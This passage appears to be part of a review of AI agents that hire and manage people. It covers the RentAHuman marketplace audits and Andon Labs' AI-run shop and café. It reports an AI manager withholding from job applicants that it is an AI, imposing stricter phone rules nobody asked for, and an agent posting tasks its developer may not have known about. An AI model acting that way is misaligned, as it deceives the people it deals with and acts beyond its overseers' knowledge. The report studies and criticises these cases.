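Decisions about what to publish are harder to trace. The text of the Robin paper mentions five candidates in the first round of testing, but FutureHouse's announcement mentions ten. FutureHouse's 2026 update highlights another drug, KL001, which was on the 2025 paper's list of drugs but not in its discussion of the results. There may be good reasons for this, but people chose which findings readers would see. These people also had an interest in the outcome, since scientists testing their employer's AI have a reason to present it favourably. Everyone who wrote the Ginkgo study, for example, was a current or former employee of the two companies that paid for it.

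Small corrections at the bench are the hardest to measure, because scientists may not notice themselves making them. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) interviewed 12 people who work in laboratories or in the field. They described relying on their senses, intuition and a feel for procedures that they found hard to put into words. Some said that explaining a problem to an AI took more effort than fixing it. A neuroscientist who implants devices in rats feared that a single mistake by an AI could waste ten hours of surgery and months of training the animal. The interviews explain why skilled workers might depart from an AI's instructions, but not how often they do.

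Written procedures need corrections. *LabCompiler* (2026) collected faulty procedures written by student teams in iGEM, a biology competition, and paired them with versions corrected by experts. It also introduced errors into 2,000 other procedures, for example by deleting an important step, to test whether AI models could find and repair them. This test covers only mistakes visible in the text, whereas a scientist running the experiment can also notice problems such as a solution turning cloudy.

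None of these studies compared scientists who followed an AI's instructions literally with scientists who were free to correct them. Such an experiment would be fairly simple for a procedure like cloning, where counting colonies gives a clear result. If both groups received the same instructions, the difference between their results would show how much the AI's success depended on the scientists' skill.

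## Online marketplaces where agents hire people (2026)

The scientists who carried out experiments for Robin and GPT-5 already worked for the organisations running the studies. An agent without access to such staff has to hire strangers, and several websites now offer to arrange this. The best known is RentAHuman, which the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched in early February 2026. Liteplo built the site in a day and a half, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026). He had several AI agents write and revise the code until it worked, Financial Express reports. The company later joined Y Combinator's spring 2026 programme, and its profile there lists a team of three.

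### How RentAHuman works

Workers create a profile with their skills, location and hourly rate. A customer can post a bounty and choose among the people who apply, or contact and book one person directly. A bounty can have between 1 and 500 places, and the price is per worker, so a single listing might offer 500 people a dollar each to follow an account on social media.

Agents can hire through MCP or another software interface, but people could also hire from the start. Dallas Innovates' *‘RentAHuman’ Platform Includes North Texans Who Can Be Rented by AI Agents*, published in the site's first month, describes browsing profiles and posting bounties by hand, and mentions connecting one's own agent as another option.

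At launch, workers received pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track the value of an ordinary currency, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. By September, workers could withdraw their earnings through the payment company Stripe, and RentAHuman charged customers an 18% fee on payments held in escrow, so a customer who offered a worker $100 paid $118. Clubic reports the fee and also says the terms of service let the company use uploaded content to train AI models.

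### One hire, step by step

Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces the marketplace's MCP server documentation, which lists every function an agent can call. Suppose the agent from the first section, which maintains a directory of local shops, needs its photograph of a storefront.

The agent first registers with a name and an email address, and receives a key to identify itself in later calls. According to the documentation, this needs no human operator. Alternatively, the agent can request a short code, which its operator enters on the website to link their account to the agent's. The copy of the marketplace's instructions described in the first section allowed posting only through a linked account. The server also has a function for checking an account's permissions, so registering alone may not give an agent full access.

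Next, the agent searches for people by skill and price, reads their profiles and reviews, and starts a conversation with one. RentAHuman notifies the worker by email, but sends each person at most one such email every four hours, so a quick exchange is only possible if the worker has the site open.

Once they agree, the agent creates a bounty for that person, with a title, a description, a price, a deadline and criteria for completion. The documentation's example offers $200 for product photographs and specifies the number of pictures, the minimum resolution, the file format and a white background. The directory's agent might ask for one photograph of the sign and the door, taken that day.

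The server then returns a link to a payment page, and the money goes into escrow when someone pays. According to the documentation, the operator pays for service bookings. Business customers with enterprise accounts skip the escrow payment and pay after confirming that the work is complete.

After the worker sends the photograph, the agent compares it with the criteria and either releases the money or opens a dispute. A dispute freezes the money until a RentAHuman administrator resolves it. If the agent does nothing, the worker gets paid automatically. In the documentation's example, this happens two days after the deadline. Automatic payment protects workers from agents that stop responding, but an agent that forgets to check the photograph will pay even for one that doesn't meet the criteria.

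If the agent has no specific person to ask, it can post an open bounty instead. The marketplace notifies the agent's software whenever someone applies, and the agent accepts or rejects each applicant. Either way, the agent can write the task, choose the worker and check the result by itself. A person usually has to make the payment, so the operator can stop the hire before any money is spent.

### Many profiles, few jobs

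RentAHuman had 130 sign-ups on its first night and 10,000 users within 48 hours, according to its founder. It claimed 392,000 people by 11 February and 776,000 by July. Clubic saw a figure above 800,000 in September, but RentAHuman claimed more than 787,000 in December, so the number may have stopped growing.

None of these figures measures how much work was done. A profile takes little effort to create, and many people probably signed up out of curiosity. In February, Gizmodo found that only a fraction of users offering their labor had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they then needed to get paid, according to Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026). The site once displayed 164,457 people for hire and 81 agents, or about 2,000 people for every agent.

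The number of jobs also looked larger than it was. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 job ads in mid-February, including one paying $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. On 20 February the home page showed 12,049 "total bounties". That day, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every publicly visible bounty and got the 303 discussed in the first section. These 303 bounties offered exactly 12,049 places in total, so the home page was almost certainly counting places. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that it showed a running total for the site's whole history, but that would make the exact match an unlikely coincidence.

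Journalists who looked for work found little. WIRED's reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for as little as $5 an hour, and no agent contacted him. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, he also applied for jobs himself, but got no reply about a $10 job that involved listening to a podcast and posting about it. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him. The delivery turned out to be a person's publicity stunt for the start-up. Rogers finally accepted a job putting up flyers and took a taxi to collect them, but they were not there. After two days he had earned nothing and lost money.

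In October, *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), a report in the Spanish newspaper El País, still described the site's success as "symbolic for now". El País reported the founder as saying that people posted most of the tasks, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026). No AI agent had hired any of the four workers covered in the reporting. Some tasks had gone unpaid, though one worker had completed a job for $70.

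Five workers are far too few to estimate what people typically earn. But Rogers tried in the first weeks and the four others spoke eight months later, so arriving too early does not fully explain his bad luck.

### What the February records show

More than half of Mehta and Deshkumar's 303 bounties (168) were still open. Requesters had cancelled 50, assigned 39 to workers, filled some of the places in another nine, and marked 37 as completed.

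Their paper states that 295 of the 303 bounties, or 97.4%, had found at least some of their workers. This cannot be right, because 168 bounties were still open. The paper also attributes 194 of the 295 to nine partially filled bounties, so 295 must be the number of filled places, which is about 2.4% of the 12,049 total. The paper does not explain why one of its tables puts the share at 0.8%.

Even 2.4% may understate how well the marketplace worked, because a few bounties with hundreds of places each dominate the total. Of the 303 bounties, 39 were assigned, nine were partially filled, and two of the completed ones had a recorded worker. If these records are accurate, about 50 bounties, or one in six, had found at least one worker.

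Bounties attracted many applicants. The paper's text gives a total of 50,953 applications, but its figures for the separate posting channels add up to 29,953, which also fits its statement that 5.3% of views led to an application. The lower total is about 100 applications for every filled place. The median bounty received 29 applications, and one received 7,815.

The remaining 35 completed bounties had no recorded worker. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that requesters got what they wanted from applicants and then closed the bounty without accepting anyone. One author tested this by applying for a job to follow an Instagram page, following the page, and sending a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application or paid.

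The paper concludes that such behaviour is widespread and systematic, but one test cannot establish that. A requester might also mark a bounty as completed after hiring someone elsewhere, losing interest or trying out the site. The test does reveal a weakness in the escrow system, which protects workers only after a requester has accepted them, so a worker who follows the page or makes the phone call while applying has no claim on the money.

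The median advertised price was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars, and more than a third of the bounties offered less than $10. Because requesters filled so few places, these prices are weak evidence of what workers earned.

### How many requesters are agents?

Of the 303 bounties, 99 (32.7%) came through MCP or another software interface, and the other 204 came through the website. Ten MCP accounts posted 47 of the 99, and the other 52 came from 18 API keys.

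Mehta and Deshkumar looked for signs that software had written and posted the 99 bounties. The busiest MCP account posted 20 bounties under three names, with a median gap of 28 seconds. Across the programmatic channels, 42% of posts came within a minute of the previous one, compared with 17% on the website. Some accounts also gave their posts nearly identical titles or, like GroundAssist in the first section, had software collect the results.

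All this is good evidence of automation, but a person with a simple script could leave the same traces. Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7% a lower bound because an agent can also operate the website through a browser. That is correct for automated posting, but the figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of delegation by agents, because some of the 99 bounties may have been entirely a person's idea.

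A few cases look more like an agent's own decision. An account named "Cursor Agent", apparently running inside a code editor, posted seven software and design tasks, and Mehta and Deshkumar point out that the developer may not have known about them. Another account, "Clawdia", asked for someone to meet a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Semafor mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. If it did this unprompted, it identified a need, arranged the errand and got a useful result, which most agents in this marketplace are not known to have done.

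The programmatic share was highest in the first three days after launch. From 10 February onwards it was 24.3%, which fits the founder's later statement that people post most of the tasks. In February the marketplace labelled nearly every bounty "human", so nobody could use its labels to check this. A second audit found that some listings carried an agent or bot label by the end of May.

### Abuse and screening

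The two researchers also labelled each bounty independently as relevant to security or not, and then settled their disagreements. They sorted the suspicious ones into six classes:

| Type of abuse | Bounties | Median price |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts for someone else to misuse | 8 | $13 |
| Posing as another person at work or in interviews | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Gathering information about places or people | 12 | $10 |
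| Faking popularity on social media | 5 | $1 |
| Helping to get around login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Signing up for services to earn someone a referral bonus | 5 | $4 |

The third class is the largest, but most of its bounties look harmless. They include GroundAssist's seven calls to a public library about its opening hours and the request for glacier photographs. Mehta and Deshkumar included them because the same method could collect information for an attack. A more worrying bounty in this class asked someone to track down a named person in San Francisco and approach them.

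The classes contain 35 bounties, about 12% of the total. Abuse was common on online job sites before AI agents arrived. Earlier research that the paper cites found that around 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a freelance marketplace, involved abuse such as creating accounts or solving CAPTCHAs. RentAHuman also lets software post such jobs, choose the workers and collect the results without a person reading anything.

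Mehta and Deshkumar tested whether simple screening would help by writing seven rules that match certain phrases or numbers. One flags bounties that direct workers to a messaging service outside the marketplace, and another flags those with many places at a low price. Together the rules flagged 52 bounties, of which the authors considered 51 abusive and one harmless.

This result is less impressive than it seems. The rules were written after the bounties had been labelled, when it was already known what they had to catch, and were then tested on the same bounties. Flagged posts that were obvious spam or tests were not counted as false alarms. The paper also counts 51 bounties as abusive but lists only 35 in its six classes, so the type of abuse is not given for at least 16.

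The rules do show how openly people posted these requests. One poster asked for 100 new accounts with shared passwords, and the bounty stayed up the whole time. A basic filter would have stopped it, although the authors say a careful poster could reword the request. They also recommend labels showing workers how a bounty was posted, escrow that a requester cannot cancel once people have applied, and requiring agents to get their operator's approval before posting certain kinds of jobs.

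### What workers have to prove

In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) defines proof burden as what a worker must reveal, record or do to show that a task was completed. For example, a worker who photographs a storefront may also have to reveal their location, identity or social-media account.

The study collected 981 listings on 31 May 2026, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Removing advertisements, offers of services and posts that asked nobody to do anything left 779. Two people read every listing and recorded which of 13 requirements it contained, and a third settled their disagreements.

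| Requirement | Share of the 779 listings |
|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 57.8% |
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% |
| Photograph | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% |
| Link | 29.7% |
| Video | 26.6% |
| Use of an outside account | 24.4% |
| Screenshot | 20.3% |
| Work or evidence on several occasions | 19.4% |
| Public post | 15.8% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% |
| Purchase, receipt or account balance | 10.3% |
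| Phone call or text message | 5.5% |

Proof of identity here means anything that identifies the individual worker, not only an official document. The figure for physical action is compatible with the February audit, in which 91.7% of bounties allowed remote work, because a task can be both remote and physical. For example, someone can photograph a shop in their own town for a requester on another continent. The February figure also comes from a setting that the requester chose, while YeckehZaare's coders read what the task involved.

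YeckehZaare also gave each listing a score from 0 to 5. The listing's most demanding requirement sets a base score of up to 4. A listing gets another point if it asks for more than one kind of evidence, another if it combines physical action with proof or repeated checks, and another if the worker has to post publicly or use an account. Any total above 5 counts as 5.

If the directory's agent asks only for a photograph of the storefront, the listing scores 3, with a base of 2 for the photograph and one point for the trip to the shop. If the agent also asks for location data to show that the worker was there, the base rises to 4. The second kind of evidence and the physical action each add a point, bringing the total to 6, which is capped at the maximum score of 5.

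The study describes scores of 4 and 5 as severe, and 438 of the 779 listings (56.2%) had one. This label can mislead. In the storefront example, it is sensible to ask for location data because a worker could otherwise send an old picture, and most people would not find the errand oppressive. YeckehZaare says the scores do not measure harm, and that a requirement may just be the task. The 438 listings contained 154 different combinations of requirements, so a worker would learn more from the list of requirements than from the score.

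The share of listings that ask for proof of identity is more informative. Workers have to decide whether to reveal who they are to a requester when they may have no way to check who the requester is, or even whether it is a person.

The study did not observe whether anyone did the work. Requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings by the time the study collected them. YeckehZaare does not treat these as failed jobs, since a cancelled listing still shows what its requester wanted.

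### Do agents ask for different things?

Of the 779 listings, 72 were labeled as posted by an agent or bot, and 676 as posted by a human. YeckehZaare excluded the remaining 31, which were labeled "other".

| Requirement or score | Agent or bot label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Action in the physical world | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| Photograph | 56.9% | 35.1% |
| Work or evidence on several occasions | 38.9% | 17.3% |
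| Proof of location | 2.8% | 11.7% |
| Physical action, repeated checks or proof of location | 75.0% | 55.3% |
| Score of 4 or 5 | 58.3% | 55.9% |

The data are too weak to establish that agents ask for physical work more often, although this would make sense because they can do much of the other work themselves. YeckehZaare chose to combine physical action, repeated checks and proof of location after seeing the results. The combined category also covers 75.0% of agent listings, the same share as physical action alone.

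The 72 agent listings also came from only 20 displayed names, and the published figures imply that one name accounted for half of them. The same name appeared on 13 listings labeled as human, so the labels are unreliable even for a single requester. Without that name, 8.3% of agent listings included requests for repeated work or evidence, compared with 16.6% of human listings.

Much of the difference between agent and human listings may come from a few requesters who wanted research fieldwork. Fieldwork made up 30 of the 72 agent listings but only 7.8% of the human ones, and all 30 met the combined measure. Of the other 42 agent listings, 24 (57%) met it, which is close to the human figure. YeckehZaare calls the pattern a hypothesis to test on new data.

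### Rival marketplaces

RentAHuman's competitors offer similar technology but list almost no jobs. In May, YeckehZaare found one listing on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four.

Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists 36 functions that agents can use on Human Pages, and the site accepts both cryptocurrency and ordinary payments. But Socket's *humanpages* page showed only 32 downloads in a week of the software that connects agents to the site. If many agents were looking for people to hire, some of that demand should have reached the smaller sites, although customers may prefer the marketplace with the most workers.

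Humwork lets agents call a verified expert when they get stuck on knowledge work, according to the company's launch statement on Y Combinator's website. This is closer to escalating a problem than to hiring someone for an errand.

### Publicity and real demand

Many of RentAHuman's best-known jobs advertised the idea of being hired by an AI. One of the first offered $100 for holding a sign that said an AI had paid for it. Futurism called sign-holding the site's "go-to gig" and compared the marketplace to a platform for marketing stunts. It also covered a lobster release for an agent called Lobsty Klawfman, which had human handlers. That job ended in a dispute over a $270 payment. Liteplo said that real companies were using the site, but Gizmodo found that one of them was his own employer.

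The company says it now has more practical customers. Its launch statement mentions collecting data for AI and robotics companies and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. There is demand for such data. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* describes many companies that record people doing everyday tasks, because robots need examples to learn from. In May, for instance, the start-up Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so it could film the cleaners' work and sell the recordings.

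This demand comes from companies, though, and may have little to do with agents. According to RentAHuman's documentation, agents cannot create its ongoing data-collection programmes through MCP. RentAHuman reserves those for a partner it calls Figure, probably the humanoid-robot company of that name. Agents can still post one-off requests for photographs and videos.

Liteplo's profile on Y Combinator's website also claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks, without specifying what customers were paying for. Task commissions are unlikely to have produced that much revenue. At the median price of $25, workers would have earned about $7,400 in total from the 295 filled places in the February audit, and an 18% fee on that would be about $1,300. This estimate is rough because it applies a later fee to a single day's listings, but it is far below $20,000.

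By December, RentAHuman's home page was aimed mostly at people and businesses. It still said that AI agents could hire people, but it promoted sign campaigns on busy corners, design comparisons, data collection, user testing and errands of any kind. Near the bottom was a separate link for customers who already had an agent. The marketplace was also selling sign-holding, once a publicity stunt for the site, as an advertising service.

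The evidence therefore suggests that most of the demand comes from people, with a small amount from agents and a good deal of publicity. It does not show that agents never hire anyone, and a business that sells errands to humans could become useful to agents later. Both audits studied advertisements, and neither followed workers through a job or asked them about it. The December home page gives the number of profiles, countries and featured publications, but not of completed tasks. RentAHuman's payment records should contain that number and the channel each customer used to post.

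## AI managers of a shop and a café (2026)

In April 2026 Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, opened two businesses where an AI agent manages the same people every day, whereas a worker on RentAHuman usually deals with a requester at most once. Luna runs Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and Mona runs Andon Café in Stockholm. Each agent recruited its own staff and gives them instructions.

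### What the lab provided

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in the fashionable Cow Hollow district, at $7,500 a month. It gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Luna also has email, a phone line and access to the security cameras. It designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, and chose the stock, which includes candles, prints, games and books. Customers order by talking to Luna on a corded telephone, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026).

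A monitoring program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts people at the lab when Luna breaks a rule, and they can step in through Slack. Leah Stamm, an employee of the lab, was Luna's main human contact. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. "The Board" is apparently its name for the people at Andon Labs.

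Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Fortune quotes the lab's promise that, "for now", "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

The café started with a much smaller budget, about $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the lab told Mona to run it profitably, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and placed job advertisements on LinkedIn. It had more trouble with Swedish bureaucracy, because many companies asked for BankID, an electronic identity that an AI cannot have. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that Mona therefore signed a three-year electricity contract with Vattenfall, which did not ask for BankID, instead of looking for the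 cheapest supplier.

Andon Labs had already written in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its earlier agents were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". The agents handled small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning, and they often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None had made a meaningful profit, even though people at the lab intervened regularly.

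### Hiring

Luna needed people to assemble furniture, put out the stock and clean. Vedomosti reports that Luna took five minutes to set up profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist and post a job description, and that about a hundred people applied. Luna interviewed about 20 of them over Google Meet with its camera off. The calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes, and Luna did most of the talking. It offered some applicants a job after a single call, and rejected computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience.

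An interviewer who talks for most of a ten-minute call learns little about the applicant. The lab regards this as a weakness, and titled its August post on Luna's management "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire".

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one remarked that Luna's camera was off, it replied that it was an AI and had no face, but it left this out of the job listing. Luna explained that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with", because it might confuse people and put off suitable applicants before they had looked at the job. According to Vedomosti, many applicants believed until the end that they were talking to a person.

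Luna behaved better than GPT-4 did in the TaskRabbit test, where the model answered a direct question with a lie. But Luna's explanation counts against it, since information that would have deterred good applicants mattered to their decision, and Luna withheld it for that reason. Applicants also had to suspect something before they could ask. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the lab's launch post, lists the omission among the behaviour problems the experiment revealed, so the lab did not try to hide it.

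A more serious accusation, that Luna paid women $2 an hour less than a man it had hired, has little support. SUCCESS reports the gap, but the detailed accounts of Luna's hiring in News Anyway and The Next Web do not mention it. Even if the figure is right, the shop has so few employees that experience or duties could explain the difference. A better test would be to give an agent many pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the wages it offers.

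Mona's hiring of staff in Stockholm attracted less attention. According to Fortune, Mona posted the job, read the CVs, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers on its own. Its hires included the barista Kajetan Grzelczak, who was behind the counter in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*

### Giving instructions

Luna gave some of its first instructions to contractors. It tried to hire a painter for the storefront but picked one in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with the location menu on Yelp, a directory of local businesses. It later found someone to paint a mural of its logo, a smiling face, at the shop. Luna could not draw the same face twice, so the versions on the merchandise and the wall differ slightly. Vedomosti reported that Luna also had the logo printed at about the size of a pea until people at the lab pointed this out.

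The painter finished the job but resented it. Claw Times, relaying an NBC News report, quotes the painter's complaint that the lab was putting workers through AI experiments that served only the lab. The painter described the work as "painting a weird smiley face on a wall for a chatbot". A clear specification would not have removed the objection, because the painter had wanted a day's work and had become part of an experiment.

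The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff rota, which an ordinary scheduling program would not have done, and emailed every employee to ask whether anyone could come in.

Most of Mona's mistakes in Stockholm involved supplies. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. According to the lab's account, which Willison quotes, Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

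On some days Mona ordered too much bread. On other days it missed the bakery's deadline, and the baristas took sandwiches off the menu or bought baked goods at a supermarket, as Ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reports. It also told a barista to expect an event for 150 people that nobody had planned, according to InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026).

Hanna Petersson, who works at Andon Labs, blamed the repeated orders on Mona's limited context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona no longer takes it into account. This plausibly explains a second box of gloves, but not the eggs, because Mona could have checked whether the café could cook them without remembering an earlier order. The egg mistake resembles Mona's permit application to the police, which included a sketch of a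 street it had never seen. In both cases, Mona lacked a fact that anyone at the location could have supplied, and it did not ask for it.

The baristas could correct Mona's mistakes because they knew what a café needs and were free to act, but Luna's staff did not always have that freedom. Two clinicians from a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, visited the shop in June and tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not accept cash, a card or an online payment, because nobody had authorised them to. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks and received payment links that failed. The mugs eventually arrived broken. A human manager who steps out usually leaves someone in charge of the till, but Luna had delegated the physical work at the counter without the authority to complete a sale.

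### Supervising

Luna can look at still images from a camera in the shop. When it saw an employee using a phone during a slow hour, it tightened the phone rules in the employee handbook without being asked. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said this felt "dystopian".

Luna was lenient in other respects. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that Luna granted time off generously and gave no warnings for 27 late arrivals. It told one employee who was running late that anyone waiting outside would survive for a few minutes.

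According to etailment, Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the employees made sure of it themselves. A manager who agrees to whatever employees ask for is most likely to fail those who do not know their rights, or who ask for something the law forbids for their own protection.

Ynet reports that Mona sent the baristas instructions on Slack, sometimes in the middle of the night. An agent has no working hours, which makes it easier for it to overlook other people's. The volunteer Larissa Schiavo had the opposite problem in 2025, when the AI Village's agents stopped for the day without telling her. A developer could solve both problems by holding messages until the recipient's next shift and telling people when to expect a reply.

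### The dismissal

On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced the first case it knew of in which an AI boss had fired a human employee. The dismissal probably happened earlier in the summer, since News Anyway says a July incident came after it. Companies had used software to dismiss people before, especially gig workers under algorithmic management, as Profil's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека* points out. This case was new because a language model acted as the employee's manager.

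Luna had written an employee handbook after someone asked whether the shop had basic rules for its staff. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning under the attendance policy, and repeated lateness after that could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. A summary of a Decoder article on the Japanese site TechFeed says that Luna wrote the handbook six days before hiring the employee and then forgot about it.

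The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. One Sunday, working alone, they opened the shop 68 minutes late. On another day they told Luna they would arrive at 10:45. Luna replied that this was no problem because the shop was always quiet between 10 and 11. The employee clocked in at 11:08. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed.

Luna's replies also made the policy hard to apply, because it counted only unexcused lateness and Luna had excused the employee each time. The employee could reasonably have concluded from the replies that being late was acceptable. Several reports say this went on for months, but 23 shifts is less than five weeks of full-time work, so either the employee worked part-time or the count covers only some of their shifts.

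Eventually the lab asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it, reviewed the employee's record and proposed a documented verbal warning. It did not recommend dismissal yet because there was "no prior formal step on file", but offered to go further if the lab saw a reason to.

A manager at the lab then told Luna that several formal conversations with the employee had already taken place offline and that something seemed to go wrong on every shift. The manager asked Luna to consider whether this was really the right place for the employee. Profil reports that Lukas Petersson later admitted this was a "leading question". Luna concluded that the earlier warnings had not worked and recommended dismissing the employee. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

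Many retellings overstate Luna's part in the dismissal. The headline of Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026) attributes the firing to the model, and Ynet's article opens with the employee arriving at work to find a dismissal message. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* is shorter but more accurate, and mentions the forgotten handbook and the prompts that led from a warning to a dismissal.

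The reports also disagree about two facts. The Next Web says that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces the lab's announcement, which names Claude Opus 4.8 as the model at the time of the dismissal. The lab has changed Luna's model more than once, so The Next Web may have named an earlier one. The Next Web also says that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, but Luna's message contradicts this on formal warnings. Luna learned of the formal conversations from the lab, so people had probably held them.

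These conversations make it harder to treat the case as a test of AI management. If people at the lab had already spoken to the employee formally, they were doing part of Luna's job and had not put the results where Luna could find them. Luna's first recommendation fitted the records it had. It changed its recommendation after receiving new information about past warnings together with a hint about the answer its employer wanted. The information alone could have justified a different recommendation under the policy, but the published messages cannot show whether Luna would have recommended dismissal without the hint.

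It is fair to say that Luna recommended the dismissal, but much less clear that Luna decided on it. The lab noticed the problem, raised the possibility of dismissing the employee, could have refused, and carried out the decision. Petersson told Business Insider that the lab would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, and that it saw no need to because the dismissal was warranted.

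### Seven models and a late opening in July

Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven leading AI models and said that most would have done the same as Luna. This suggests that the outcome did not depend on a quirk of Opus 4.8. But if each model received the lab's hint as well as the attendance record, the result may only show that models tend to agree with a hint from their employer. The lab could test this by giving some models the same record without the hint, and others the hint with the record of an employee who is rarely late.

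A replay also cannot test the failure that the lab considers most important, which is that Luna went for weeks without noticing that a decision was needed. The replay starts after someone has gathered the evidence and asked for a decision.

An incident in July is more informative about this, because Luna was managing the shop as usual. By then it was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. An employee said they would be half an hour late, then stopped replying and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna told them not to stress and to get there safely, and recorded "no issue". The newer model had made the same kind of mistake, even after someone had already lost a job over lateness.

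Petersson concluded that a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner, and that the experiment had not shown AI managers to be more ruthless than people. The lab attributes the delay to general weaknesses in current agents, which it says follow direct instructions well but forget earlier decisions and seldom act on their own initiative.

Luna's other behaviour supports the claim about forgetting more than the claim about initiative. It made a strict new rule on phones without being prompted. When the employee whose dismissal the lab had already approved said they were going out during a shift, Luna wrote "STOP, please do not leave" and told them to turn around immediately if they had already gone. When the camera showed an empty shop with the door open, Luna reported a significant performance issue to the Board.

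In both cases, a single image or message was enough to reveal the problem. To notice that someone is late for most of their shifts, a manager has to keep a complete record and review it, but Luna had recorded only about a third of the late arrivals. Ordinary attendance software could count them and alert Luna at the third. Luna would still have to decide what to do, but it would no longer have to rely on its memory to notice the problem.

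Luna's leniency may not last. According to etailment, Petersson mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more money. He also told TIME that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless in pursuing goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. A profit-seeking operator has a reason to choose the harsher model, so Luna's leniency is weak evidence of how later AI managers would treat their staff.

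### What the staff say

Felix Carson, an employee of Andon Market, told TIME that he found working for an AI disgusting and was there because he needed a job. He agreed that the AI was lenient and that a human manager would probably have fired his colleague earlier. He said that being able to build something does not mean one should, and he hoped AI managers would not become common.

Carson's objection therefore does not depend on being treated badly, and it would still apply to a better version of Luna. The participants in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment did not seem to mind that an AI had assigned their work, but their task lasted only ten minutes. A manager has far more power over someone who needs the job to pay the rent.

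The baristas in Stockholm complained more about extra work. One said he worried about every delivery because he never knew what Mona had ordered, according to Ynet. Another said Mona would have found it very hard to manage without someone physically there to put things right. Like the staff who kept Claudius's shop running, the baristas did a good deal of management work that was not in their job description.

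The dismissed employee has not given an account and did not reply when TIME asked for comment. TIME agreed with Andon Labs not to identify the employee. Nearly everything known about the dismissal therefore comes from Andon Labs, which carried it out. The employee might have explained the lateness, what the offline conversations were about, and whether Luna's friendly replies had been reassuring.

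### The money

By August, the shop's account balance had fallen by $38,814 in five months, to $61,186. The shop took in about $20,000 during that time. Soon after the opening, Luna estimated that the shop could make a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

The balance probably makes the shop look healthier than it is. If the shop's income went into the account, Luna spent roughly $59,000 from it. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which leaves about $21,500 for wages and stock, but two full-time employees at $20 an hour would alone cost $32,000 over 20 weeks. The lab must be paying some of these costs from other funds. It also owes Anthropic about $20,000 for the use of Claude, as much as the shop earned. Rent, wages at that rate and AI costs would total almost $90,000, more than four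 times the shop's income.

Luna is responsible for some of the losses. It charges $48 for Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which normally costs $25. But the lab chose the location, and the shop's income of about $4,000 a month would not cover much more than half of the rent. Nobody has run the same shop with a human manager, so the losses don't show how much worse Luna has done than a person would have.

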